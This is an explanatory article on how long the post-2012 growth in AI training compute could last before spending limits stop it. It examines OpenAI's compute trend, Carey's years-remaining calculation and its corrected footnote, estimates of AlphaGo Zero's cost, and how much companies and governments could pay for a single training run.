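# Spending-limit calculations for the 3.4-month doubling of AI training compute

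## The 3.4-month doubling and OpenAI's view of its limits

Spending-limit calculations are estimates of how long the computing power behind the largest artificial intelligence systems can keep growing before nobody can pay for it. They date from 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, researchers at OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, published *AI and compute* (2018) on 16 May. They reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in all. Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Carey (2018) argued that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Carey estimated that the largest private companies could no longer afford it after about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and the United States government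 after five or six, or up to ten if specialised hardware made computation much cheaper. Other writers disagreed about what this meant for when advanced AI might arrive, and made their own assumptions about spending in later forecasts. The whole debate relies on OpenAI's chart, and so on what Amodei and Hernandez counted.

### Training runs and their units

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the single computation that sets them. The computer passes examples through the network (the forward pass), measures the error, calculates how each parameter contributed to it (the backward pass), adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats, often going through the whole data set dozens of times. Nearly all of this work is addition and multiplication. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation,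 or FLOP, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOPs it performs.

The totals are unwieldy, so OpenAI used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, to which OpenAI compares it, the unit measures an amount of work, not speed. A machine running at 10^14 operations a second takes ten days to do one petaflop/s-day.

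The trend runs from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days to train, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its training took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days by the figure Carey uses, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 320,000 times as much as AlexNet, or five and a half orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

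Compute doubled a little over 18 times in the about 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, or once every 3.3 months. A line fitted through all the systems on the chart gives a doubling time of 3.4 months. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year. For 3.4 months that is 11.5, which OpenAI rounds to "roughly a factor of 10 each year".

### How OpenAI counted

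Few research papers of the time stated their training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez had to estimate it, using one of two methods. When a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations in one forward pass, multiplied by three to allow for the backward pass, and multiplied again by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. For AlexNet, they used 1.2 million images, 90 passes and 0.75 billion add-multiply pairs per image, counting each pair as two operations. The result was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

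Where the description was too thin, they worked from the hardware. The AlexNet paper mentions two graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do many simple operations at once) running for five to six days. Each could in theory do 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second, and OpenAI assumed that a GPU in practice achieves a third of its rated speed. Two chips, 5.5 days and a third of the rated speed come to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, close to the first answer. OpenAI printed both results for five systems, in petaflop/s-days:

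| System | Counting operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

The methods never differ by more than a factor of about 1.4, which is within the accuracy OpenAI claims, a factor of 2 to 3. Amodei and Hernandez also confirmed most of the figures with the researchers who had built the systems. Other points are less certain. For Google's neural machine translation system, they multiplied a hardware count by about 32 to allow for a production version that saw far more data than the one in the paper, and 32 is the geometric midpoint of a guess between 10 and 100. The printed examples do not include AlphaGo Zero, the point that most affects the top of the trend line.

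The trend would hold even if the estimates contained errors much larger than the ones the cross-checks reveal. If the AlexNet figure were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero figure three times too high, compute would have grown about 36,000-fold between them, and the doubling time would be four months. With both errors reversed, the doubling time would be a little under three months.

The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI plotted fifteen results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information for an estimate. The line therefore tracks the largest training runs, in a field where compute use varied widely. Among the results that OpenAI listed separately as having used little compute was *Attention is all you need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days,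 some 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero's in the same year. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing system, is on the main chart although it used only 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less than AlexNet, so "a lot of compute for their time" seems to be a matter of judgement. With so few points, one or two exceptional projects can set the slope. Later estimates based on many more models show slower growth. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, found growth of about 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024.

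### From 3.5 months to 3.4

OpenAI published two versions of the doubling time. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which went up the day after OpenAI's post, preserves the original wording. In that version, Amodei and Hernandez gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month doubling for Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which people often use as shorthand for general hardware improvement. An 18-month doubling would have increased compute 12-fold over the period. OpenAI later changed the doubling time to 3.4 months, the Moore's law figure to two years, and the 12-fold comparison to 7-fold, and added a footnote marked as a correction.

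The first change, from 3.5 to 3.4 months, only corrects the rounding, since OpenAI's original caption already gave the fitted value as 3.43 months. It shortens the time for a tenfold increase from 11.6 months to 11.3, a small difference given that the data are uncertain by a factor of 2 to 3. The figure of 300,000 did not change. The change to Moore's law matters more because it lowers the share of the growth credited to better hardware and so raises the share that someone had to pay for.

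### Why faster growth meant dearer runs

The cost of a training run is its training compute times the price of compute, in dollars per unit of computation. If compute doubles while the price halves, the cost stays the same.

OpenAI named three causes of the growth. Chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs (processors that Google designed for neural networks) did more operations per dollar, researchers found ways to use more chips on one network at the same time, and laboratories were willing to pay for those chips. OpenAI thought the last two had mattered most. Those two also raise the cost of training, since using a hundred chips for a week costs a hundred times as much as using one. Cheaper operations help hold that cost down.

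The effects of parallel computing and money are easier to separate in the history than in the arithmetic. According to OpenAI, most of the large results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, because few laboratories had the software and equipment to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100 GPUs, with diminishing returns because each extra chip improved the network less as researchers split a batch of examples among more of them. In 2016 and 2017, researchers could use more chips effectively thanks to larger batches, faster connections between chips, and methods that are easy to run in parallel, such as automated searches that train thousands of candidate networks at once. Before then, even a rich laboratory would have gained little by spending ten million dollars on one network. Progress in parallel computing made such spending possible, but laboratories still had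 to decide to spend the money.

By OpenAI's figures, AlexNet used 11 GPU-days, while Neural Architecture Search, Google's automated search for better network designs, used 800 GPUs for 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days. Each of the later GPUs was about 2.7 times as fast. Compute therefore rose more than 5,000-fold, mostly because GPU time rose about 2,000-fold.

Dividing the whole trend in the same way requires a figure for the price of compute, and the sources disagree on it. If the price had halved every two years, as in OpenAI's corrected version of Moore's law, cheaper operations would account for a factor of 7 in the 300,000-fold increase, and spending on the largest run would have risen about 43,000-fold. But Moore's law is about transistors, and prices need not follow it. Carey allowed for a tenfold fall in price over 4 to 12 years, which implies that spending rose between roughly 12,000-fold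 and 100,000-fold over the five and a half years of the trend. On any of these figures, higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute, and spending could rise this much only because the early runs cost very little.

An addendum that OpenAI published in November 2019 shows the break around 2012 more clearly. It extends the data back to 1959, the date OpenAI gives for the perceptron, an early learning machine with a single layer of adjustable connections. Between 1959 and 2012, the compute in headline results doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Researchers could have kept up that pace on a more or less constant budget by buying newer machines, but they could not have kept up the post-2012 pace that way. OpenAI saw little sign of AI's funding booms and busts in the older data. It attributed the change of pace to a combination of how much compute researchers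 were able to use and how much they were willing to spend on larger experiments.

OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates and left out expert systems, the programs of hand-written rules that attracted much of the investment in AI before 2012. The addendum also adds no newer systems. It describes the modern era as running "from 2012 to now", but the latest systems on its chart are AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, both from 2017.

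### Where OpenAI expected the trend to stop

Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI expected cost eventually to limit the number of chips used for training, and physics to limit the efficiency of each chip, but neither limit seemed close to them. They believed that the largest runs of early 2018 used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The cost attributable to one run was much lower, since the chips would be reused for other projects. Companies were also using most of their neural-network computing for inference (running finished models), and could switch some of those chips to training or buy much larger fleets. New firms were designing chips specifically for AI. With enough economic incentive, Amodei and Hernandez wrote, the trend could continue for "several more years". The world's hardware budget was about $1 trillion a year, "so absolute limits remain far away".

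That last remark is true of dollars but misleading about time. Take $5 million as a middle value for the hardware behind the largest run. The world's yearly hardware budget is 200,000 times that, or fewer than 18 doublings, which take five years at 3.4 months each. If the price of compute halves every two years, the limit arrives less than a year later. No single project could buy every computer sold on Earth, so the practical limit had to come sooner. "Several more years" was about as much as OpenAI's own numbers allowed. The post doesn't include this calculation, and it concludes cautiously that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

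Six weeks later, on 26 June 2018, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, argued before two subcommittees of the House of Representatives that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come sooner than most people expected. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman's main evidence was compute. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he expected the trend to continue but did not say for how long. He gave a period only for a looser claim, that current methods allowed "substantial increases in compute each year for at least the next five years", which would be true even if compute only doubled every year.

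He went further in his spoken testimony than in his written statement. In the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he gave the doubling time of three and a half months and the 300,000-fold increase, and then said, "we expect this to continue for the next five years". He said this would need only proven hardware, with no breakthrough in quantum or optical computing. The written statement uses a similar phrase about quantum and optical technology, but to describe the products of the 45 or more chip start-ups that OpenAI was following.

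Brockman's next comparison makes it hard to attribute the difference to the brevity of a five-minute speech. He asked the members to imagine a phone battery that lasts a day, then 800 years, and then, five years later, 100 million years. The first step is the 300,000-fold increase. The second is a factor of 125,000, close to the roughly 145,000 that five more years of doubling every three and a half months would give, so he was describing the full trend. On the same assumptions as before, $5 million of hardware in 2018 would have become about $130 billion of hardware behind a single run in 2023.

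Carey quoted the spoken sentence in a footnote and called it "a bold prediction". By his figures, private companies would fall behind the trend before the five years were over, and the government could keep up for at most another year.

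## Carey's calculation of the years remaining

Two weeks after Brockman gave Congress a period of five years without a budget, Carey set a budget and calculated how long spending would take to reach it. He needed to know how fast the cost of the largest experiment was rising, what the largest experiment at the time had cost, and the most that anyone might pay for one. The calculation fits on one line, but this section works through it step by step, partly because Carey made a small mistake in it.

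### The formula and its inputs

The calculation is easiest to follow in factors of ten. Suppose compute grows by *g* factors of ten a year while the price of compute falls by *p* factors of ten a year. Cost is compute times price, so it grows by *g − p* factors of ten a year. The years remaining are the number of factors of ten between the current cost and the spending limit, divided by that rate:

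years remaining = log10(limit / current cost) / (*g − p*)

Enormous spending limits give such short periods because the number of years depends on the logarithm of the increase in cost. An increase from $10 million to $200 billion is a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 factors of ten, so it would take 4.3 years if cost rose exactly tenfold each year.

Carey used these inputs:

| Input | Value | In factors of ten |
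|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute | tenfold every 0.97 years | *g* = 1.03 a year |
| Fall in price, recent trend | tenfold every 12 years | *p* = 0.083 a year |
| Fall in price, long-run trend | tenfold every 4 years | *p* = 0.25 a year |
| Current cost | $10 million | |
| Company limit | $20 billion | 3.3 above current cost |
| Government limit | $200 billion | 4.3 above current cost |

Carey's calculation assumes that compute grows at the rate OpenAI first stated, doubling every 3.5 months. It sets the government limit at about 1% of the United States' yearly output, and the company limit at roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. The calculation doesn't show whether those limits were sensible.

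The two price trends come from earlier work by AI Impacts. Over the previous 25 years, the number of operations a dollar could buy had risen tenfold about every four years. More recent prices were improving much more slowly, by a factor of ten in 10 to 16 years on one measure and in 12 years on another. Carey used both the long-run and the recent rates, so every result he gives is a range. Even the faster rate is slow compared with the growth of compute. According to *On AI and Compute*, a forum essay that retells his argument, compute per dollar grows 4 to 12 times more slowly than compute itself.

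Carey did not discuss a mismatch between the price data and the hardware used. The recent price trend is for single-precision arithmetic, a standard format for scientific and graphics work, but AlphaGo Zero generated its training games on Google's TPUs, whose arithmetic is less precise. If such chips were lowering the price of neural-network arithmetic faster than general hardware was, *p* should be higher and the years remaining longer. Carey did allow for specialised hardware, but in a separate scenario.

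### What AlphaGo Zero cost

The $10 million figure is the weakest input. It covers the computation for AlphaGo Zero's final training run and the experiments before it. Carey called it a rough estimate and based it on two lines of evidence.

The first was the purchase price of the hardware. Carey quoted a passage in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the company had trained the system on hardware costing as much as $35 million. According to the passage, other DeepMind projects used the same machines. Carey subtracted an amount for those projects, added some for electricity and similar expenses, and arrived at $10 million to $30 million.

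Hassabis has not always given the same figure for the hardware. In October 2017, he estimated it at $25 million in Nature's news report *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*. The report describes the hardware as four TPUs, which would make each chip worth more than $6 million. This is probably a confusion between the hardware used for playing and the hardware used for training. DeepMind listed AlphaGo Zero as a four-TPU system in its publicity, but four TPUs were what one machine used to play a game. Hassabis's estimate makes sense only for the whole fleet that played the training games.

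A larger problem is that buying a machine costs far more than using it for a few weeks. The longer of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs took 40 days. If DeepMind had written the hardware off over three years, a common assumption, those 40 days would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.3 million. Reaching even $10 million would require charging nearly a third of the value of a $35 million fleet to AlphaGo Zero. That could be fair if development occupied the machines for about a year, but Carey offered no evidence of how long it did.

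As his second line of evidence, Carey wrote that the final run would have cost $35 million if each TPU had cost the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public. The March 2018 blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* gives the same total and shows the calculation. Carey's figure is unrelated to Hassabis's, which is also $35 million.

DeepMind's paper did not give the number of machines, so the blogger inferred it. In the shorter, three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and took about 0.4 seconds per move. At an average of 211 moves a game, that is 1.03 billion moves, or about 115,000 machine-hours. Finishing in three days would have required 1,595 machines with four TPUs each, or 6,380 chips, which would cost $2.99 million at the public price. The 40-day run had 29 million games and a network with twice as many layers, so the blogger multiplied by 5.9 for the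 games and by 2 for the slower moves, and got $35.35 million.

The multiplication is right, but three of the steps are guesses. The blogger supplied the average number of moves per game. The doubling of thinking time assumes that nothing else about the longer run changed, and if DeepMind kept to 0.4 seconds a move, the cost falls to about $18 million. The count of machines assumes that each played one game at a time. The number of chips is at least plausible, because AlphaZero, the successor system, generated its games on 5,000 TPUs. Spreading $25 million over 6,380 chips also gives about $3,900 a chip, a believable price for a processor. The blogger presented the total as a rough estimate for someone outside Google and warned that the public rate probably included a sizeable profit margin.

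Carey wrote that cloud computing was "probably 10x more expensive" than Google's internal costs, so he estimated that the final run cost about $3 million and the whole experiment between $3 million and $10 million. He gave no source for the tenfold markup, and his estimates depend on it. With a threefold markup, the final run alone would have cost about $12 million.

The estimate based on hardware was $10–30 million, and the one based on rental prices was $3–10 million. Carey used $10 million, the only figure in both ranges. This is a reasonable compromise, but it hardly shows that the two methods agree.

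OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives a lower estimate of single-digit millions of dollars for the hardware and much less for any one run. Carey's estimate for a single experiment is higher than OpenAI's for the hardware, even though Hernandez was among the people Carey thanked for discussing the post with him. Hassabis's $25 million is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure, since AlphaGo Zero was the largest run on the chart. A cautious estimate from all this evidence is that the final run cost between $1 million and $35 million.

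### The results and a slip in a footnote

With these inputs, Carey found that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the government could sustain the trend for five to six years and companies for about 3.5 to 4.5, because the cost would reach the companies' limit after one fewer tenfold increase. New hardware that made compute 1,000 times cheaper, beyond the ordinary fall in prices, would add three to four years.

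The summary figure of "3.5-10 years" runs from the scenario of a company with no new hardware and slowly falling prices to that of a government with 1,000-fold cheaper hardware in addition to quickly falling prices. Most of the range's width comes from changing who pays and what they can buy, rather than from Carey's uncertainty about any single case. The 1,000-fold improvement is a supposition, for which he cited no hardware in development.

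The mistake is in his third footnote, where he works out how long cost takes to rise tenfold. For the slower fall in prices he wrote:

12 / (12 × 0.96889 − 1) = 1.129 years

Dividing top and bottom by 12 gives 1 / (0.96889 − 1/12). The 1/12 is a rate, the number of factors of ten by which price falls each year. But 0.96889 is a duration, the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. Carey needed the rate at which compute grows, which is 1/0.96889, or 1.032 factors of ten a year. The correct expression is 1 / (1.032 − 0.083), which gives 1.05 years. For the faster fall in prices, the same correction gives 1.28 years instead of Carey's 1.39.

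The slip had little effect because 0.969 is close to 1 and so nearly equals its reciprocal. With other inputs, the footnote's expression goes badly wrong. If compute took two years to grow tenfold, the expression would imply that cost grew tenfold in about six months, faster than compute, even though each operation was getting cheaper. OpenAI's corrected doubling time of 3.4 months makes the trend faster, which should shorten the time it can last, but Carey's expression would lengthen it.

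The corrected figures in the table are recalculated from Carey's inputs and do not appear in his post. The table gives his own figures as they were before he rounded them for the text.

| | Carey, as published | Corrected, 3.5-month doubling | Corrected, 3.4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for cost to rise tenfold | 1.13–1.39 | 1.05–1.28 | 1.02–1.23 |
| Years remaining, company ($20 billion) | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 | 3.4–4.1 |
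| Years remaining, government ($200 billion) | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Extra years from 1,000-fold cheaper hardware | 3.4–4.2 | 3.2–3.8 | 3.1–3.7 |
| Longest case (government with new hardware) | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

Putting these times back into the cost formula confirms the correction. After 4.53 years, with price falling tenfold every 12 years, cost has grown by 4.53 × 0.949 = 4.3 factors of ten, from $10 million to Carey's limit of $200 billion. At his 4.86 years the run would cost about $400 billion, twice his limit, and at the 5.98 years he got from the faster fall in prices, about $480 billion.

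Correcting the error hardly changes Carey's headline range. The short end stays at 3.5 years, because he had already rounded it down from 3.7, and the long end drops from ten years to a little over nine. The error matters more for the size of the last affordable run, because each extra year on the trend multiplies compute by more than ten. Carey projected that by the end of his window the largest experiment would take between 1.3 × 10^7 and 5.6 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. The corrected range is 7 × 10^6 to 8 × 10^12, so the top falls sevenfold. The bottom of the corrected range, a company's last run on the trend, is about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Carey compared his projections with estimates of the human brain's computation, but those estimates span so many factors of ten that a sevenfold change seldom affects the result.

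### Brockman's five years

In a footnote, Carey applied the calculation to Brockman's forecast to two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives. Allowing the government up to a year beyond Brockman's five was generous, since it relied on the longer of Carey's two government figures. The shorter one, 4.9 years, ends just before Brockman's period does. After the correction, five years is in the middle of the government's range of 4.5 to 5.5 years and well outside the companies' range.

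On Carey's inputs, a training run that kept up with the trend would cost between $81 billion and $555 billion after five years, depending on how fast compute prices fell. The lower figure is four times his spending limit for a company.

For Brockman to be right, compute would have to double every 3.5 months for five years, an increase of about 145,000-fold. A company that raised its spending from $10 million to $20 billion could pay for a 2,000-fold increase, so the price of compute would have to fall 72-fold to cover the rest. The trends that Carey used give a fall of between 2.6-fold and 18-fold over five years. A government could spend ten times as much and would need only a sevenfold fall, equivalent to a tenfold fall every 5.8 years, which is within Carey's range. The forecast was therefore possible on Carey's terms if a state paid for the runs, or if specialised chips beat the historical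 trend in prices by a factor of four or more.

Brockman had something like the second possibility in mind, since he was counting on new chips from the start-ups that OpenAI was following. When Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why he expected general AI sooner than the government's auditors did, Brockman talked of "about ten orders of magnitude" of growth in compute. The 300,000-fold increase already achieved accounts for five and a half of those, so he was again assuming roughly five more years at full speed. Neither his written statement nor his spoken one includes a cost for such a run. Carey's footnote supplied that cost, and their disagreement is over who would pay and how quickly the new chips would cut the price.

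### Which inputs matter

An error in the starting cost or the limit matters much less than one would expect. Both sit inside the logarithm, so a tenfold error in either moves the date by the time cost takes to rise tenfold, which is 1.05 to 1.28 years. Doubling the limit buys four or five months. This is why the poor evidence about AlphaGo Zero does not sink the calculation:

| Starting cost | Company | Government |
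|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.5–5.5 years | 5.6–6.8 years |
| $3 million | 4.0–4.9 years | 5.1–6.2 years |
| $10 million (Carey's figure) | 3.5–4.2 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| $35 million | 2.9–3.5 years | 4.0–4.8 years |

The lowest and highest starting costs differ by a factor of 35, but the dates calculated from them differ by less than two years. Counting only the final training run, which Carey put at about $3 million, extends the trend by roughly seven or eight months.

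Falling prices have a moderate effect on the result. Carey's two rates of price decline are far apart, but choosing one over the other shifts the date by less than a year because both are small compared with the growth of compute. The government would have 4.2 years if prices did not fall, and about eight if they fell tenfold every two years, twice as fast as the long-run trend.

The growth rate of compute is the input that counts. It sits in the denominator, and the fall in prices is subtracted from it, so halving the growth of compute more than halves the growth of cost. The years remaining then more than double:

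| Doubling time of compute | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 3.5–4.2 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| 5 months | 5.2–7.0 years | 6.7–9.1 years |
| 7 months | 7.6–12 years | 9.9–16 years |
| 12 months | 15–65 years | 20–84 years |
| 24 months | 49 years or never | 64 years or never |

In the last row, compute grows at about the pace OpenAI found for the decades before 2012. If prices fall tenfold every four years, the cost of the largest run falls at that pace and never reaches a spending limit. The choice between the two price trends hardly changes the answer at a doubling time of 3.5 months, but changes it by decades at 12 months. A spending-limit calculation is precise only when compute grows much faster than its price falls.

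This is awkward because the growth rate was an estimate from fifteen selected systems, and the calculation assumes that it stays constant until the money runs out. A later, direct estimate of cost growth suggests a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combined estimates of training compute with GPU prices for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The cost of the final training run grew by about 0.5 factors of ten a year, compared with the 0.78 to 0.95 that Carey's inputs imply. With that rate in the formula and everything else unchanged, a company would have 6.6 years and the government 8.6.

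The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's set is much broader than the record-setting runs on OpenAI's chart, it includes systems that appeared after Carey wrote, and the estimated costs could be several times too high or too low. Those cost errors affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect any single cost, unless they drift in one direction over time. The result does not show that Carey was wrong about the growth of the largest runs from 2012 to 2017, but it suggests how quickly his window widens if the few largest projects stop growing faster than the rest.

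### What the upper bounds bound

Carey stated that his figures were upper bounds. The trend might stop sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful than investors hoped. His calculation does not imply that anyone would want to spend $20 billion on an experiment, or that a government would try to match the Manhattan Project. He calculated when the trend would become impossible. Forecasting when it would actually end would also require some estimate of the return on that spending.

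These bounds hold only for the assumed spending limits, and a higher limit, a cheaper starting run or faster-falling prices would each push them later. They also limit only how long one growth rate can last, not whether compute keeps growing afterwards. Carey noted that once the money ran out, cheaper hardware could still let experiments grow slowly. The trend could also slow before spending reached the limit. If laboratories had slowed to a doubling every seven months from 2018 onwards, they would have broken the trend at once, as Carey's upper bound allows, and taken at least twice as long to reach the limit. The 3.5 to 4.5 years are therefore the longest the 3.5-month doubling could last under Carey's assumptions. They show when companies would reach $20 billion runs only if the doubling never slowed.

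Carey wrote that the trend could continue for much more than a decade only if economic output grew tenfold or more each year, which he thought conceivable only if some extremely powerful AI produced the growth. Falling prices would account for part of the growth in compute, so the corrected figure is six- to ninefold a year, which is hardly less extreme. Ordinary economic growth of 4% a year, with the government limit rising at the same rate, would extend the trend by only one or two months.

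The last adjustment is to the start date. Carey counted the years from July 2018 and treated AlphaGo Zero as the largest current experiment, but DeepMind (2017) had announced it on 18 October 2017, almost nine months earlier, and must have finished the training before that. If the trend had held, someone would have run an experiment more than five times as large by July, costing $37 million to $49 million. If nobody had, the trend had already paused.

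Counting from the announcement, the corrected figures imply that the trend would end between April 2021 and January 2022 for a company and between about May 2022 and April 2023 for the government. Counting from Carey's post, it would end between January and September 2022 for a company and between January 2023 and January 2024 for the government.

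## How much anyone could spend on one training run

All of those dates depend on a spending limit, the most that an actor could pay for one training run. Carey set his two limits, $20 billion for a company and $200 billion for the United States government, in a few sentences. Small errors in these limits hardly matter, but large ones do. Large errors are easy to make because a training run has no single price, companies and governments can raise money they do not yet have, and AI itself may bring in more.

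### One run, several prices

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $800 million to buy. They put the amortised cost of the training run at $40 million, which covers electricity and the hardware value the run used up. They assumed that chips lose value as better ones appear and are worth about 72% of their price after a year. A three-month run therefore uses up roughly 8% of the value of its machines, which can then be used for other work.

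A company's yearly compute bill covers much more than one training run, including experiments, failed attempts and answering users' requests. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, not counting the compute for serving users. An industry's yearly capital expenditure is broader still because it includes everything its firms spend on lasting assets, from chips to Amazon's warehouses.

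Carey's formula divides a spending limit by a starting cost, so both should be the same kind of cost, but they are not. His $10 million for AlphaGo Zero is closest to an amortised cost, while his limits are closest to purchase costs, meaning the money an actor could spend in a year. If the limits were amortised costs, a three-month run would need about $250 billion of hardware at the company limit and $2.5 trillion at the government limit.

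By Hassabis's figures, AlphaGo Zero's hardware cost $25 million to $35 million to buy. Compared with that purchase price, $20 billion would keep a company on the trend for 2.9 to 3.7 years instead of 3.5 to 4.2. Using amortised costs for both runs gives the same answer if the runs last equally long, because each then uses the same share of its hardware's value. Comparing a purchase budget with an amortised cost overstates the time. The 40-day run's share of the hardware was worth about $1 million, and comparing $20 billion with that gives 4.5 to 5.5 years, up to two years too long. Carey's $10 million is between the amortised cost and the purchase price, so the mismatch adds only five to eight months to his result.

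### What a company could pay

Carey took $20 billion as the most a company could spend on one experiment, based on the 2017 research and development budgets of Amazon ($22.6 billion) and Google ($16.6 billion), the two largest. He gave no reason for choosing research budgets. A company could not put its whole research budget into one training run and still pay its researchers. But $20 billion understates the total a company could spend, because companies usually record data centre purchases as capital expenditure, separately from research, and can also draw on profits, reserves and loans.

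Operating cash flow, the money a business brings in after its running costs, is a more natural limit for a firm that funds its own spending. Five companies now dominate AI infrastructure: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet. Their capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%, according to Epoch AI. It fitted both trends to data from 2023 to early 2026 and projected that they would cross around the third quarter of 2026. They did cross at about that time. In their latest quarter, the five firms bought $230.4 billion of property and equipment and had about $198.6 billion of operating cash flow, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft had enough operating cash flow to cover its purchases.

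They kept spending after crossing that line because they could raise money elsewhere. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), a report by the regional Italian news outlet LaC News24. At the start of the year, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements had expected this shift from cash flow to debt in *Financing the AI boom* (2026).

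Companies can also keep data centres off their own balance sheets. Williams (2025), in *16 charts that explain the AI boom*, described how Meta took a 20% stake in a $27 billion joint venture to build a data centre in Louisiana that Meta will operate. Meta agreed to compensate its partners if the site lost much of its value in the first 16 years. Laboratories without large profits can also benefit from such arrangements. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, observed that the leading AI firms in effect borrow the creditworthiness of the cloud companies whose data centres they use.

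When a company spends investors' money, its limit depends on their expectations, which can fall as well as rise. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS Intelligence, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre owners to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending.

Companies could switch chips from serving users to training, as OpenAI remarked, and this weakens the company limit more than any change in borrowing does. A firm that already owns the chips has already paid for them, so the cost of a new run is depreciation, electricity and the income lost while the machines are away from paying work. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $41 billion, twice Carey's company limit, with roughly two-thirds of that going to computing equipment. But at the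 rate of depreciation that Cottier and colleagues used, a 100-day run on the whole campus would use up only some $2.4 billion of equipment value. A company that built the campus for its customers could do such a run without having to approve $41 billion for an experiment.

Reusing chips a company already owns has limits. OpenAI warned in the same post that the compute used to train one model differs greatly from the total a company owns, because software and hardware restrict how many chips can usefully work on one network. Chips spread over many sites are even harder to use for a single run. Reuse would also help the government little, because it has no comparable fleet serving customers and would have to buy or requisition one.

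### What a government could pay

Carey set the government's spending limit at 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), the same share that Ajeya Cotra later used as a cap in her 2020 forecast of advanced AI. As precedents, he wrote that the United States had spent 1% of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and about 0.5% a year on NASA during the Apollo programme of Moon landings.

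The Manhattan Project figure comes from a misreading. Carey's source, a 2017 Harvard study by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, says that the project's three-year cost of $2 billion came to nearly 1% of GDP in 1945. That divides three years of spending by one year of output, so the yearly average was about 0.3%. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the peak year at 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. Those percentages imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP, a wartime level that fits 1945 better than 1946, which the report names as the peak year.

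The Apollo figures differ because some count only the Moon programme and others count all of NASA. According to the Congressional Research Service, NASA received $4.5 billion in the 1966 fiscal year, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. These amounts are 0.55% and 0.37% of the $815 billion that Carey used for 1966 GDP, so his "~0.5%" for NASA is sound. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) gives 0.8% for NASA, which would require a budget of about $6.5 billion, nearly 50% more than Carey and the Congressional Research Service give. The paper and the Congressional Research Service both give 0.4% for the Manhattan Project.

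Carey also mentioned a much more expensive precedent, American spending on nuclear weapons in the years after World War II. He put it at 4.5% of GDP, which he called "a little higher" than 1%. That figure is probably too high for most of the period, because it is the weapons' average share of the defence budget over 1947 to 1952 multiplied by defence's share of GDP in 1952 alone, when the country was at war in Korea. Still, the example shows that a frightened government can spend well over 1% of GDP on one technology for years.

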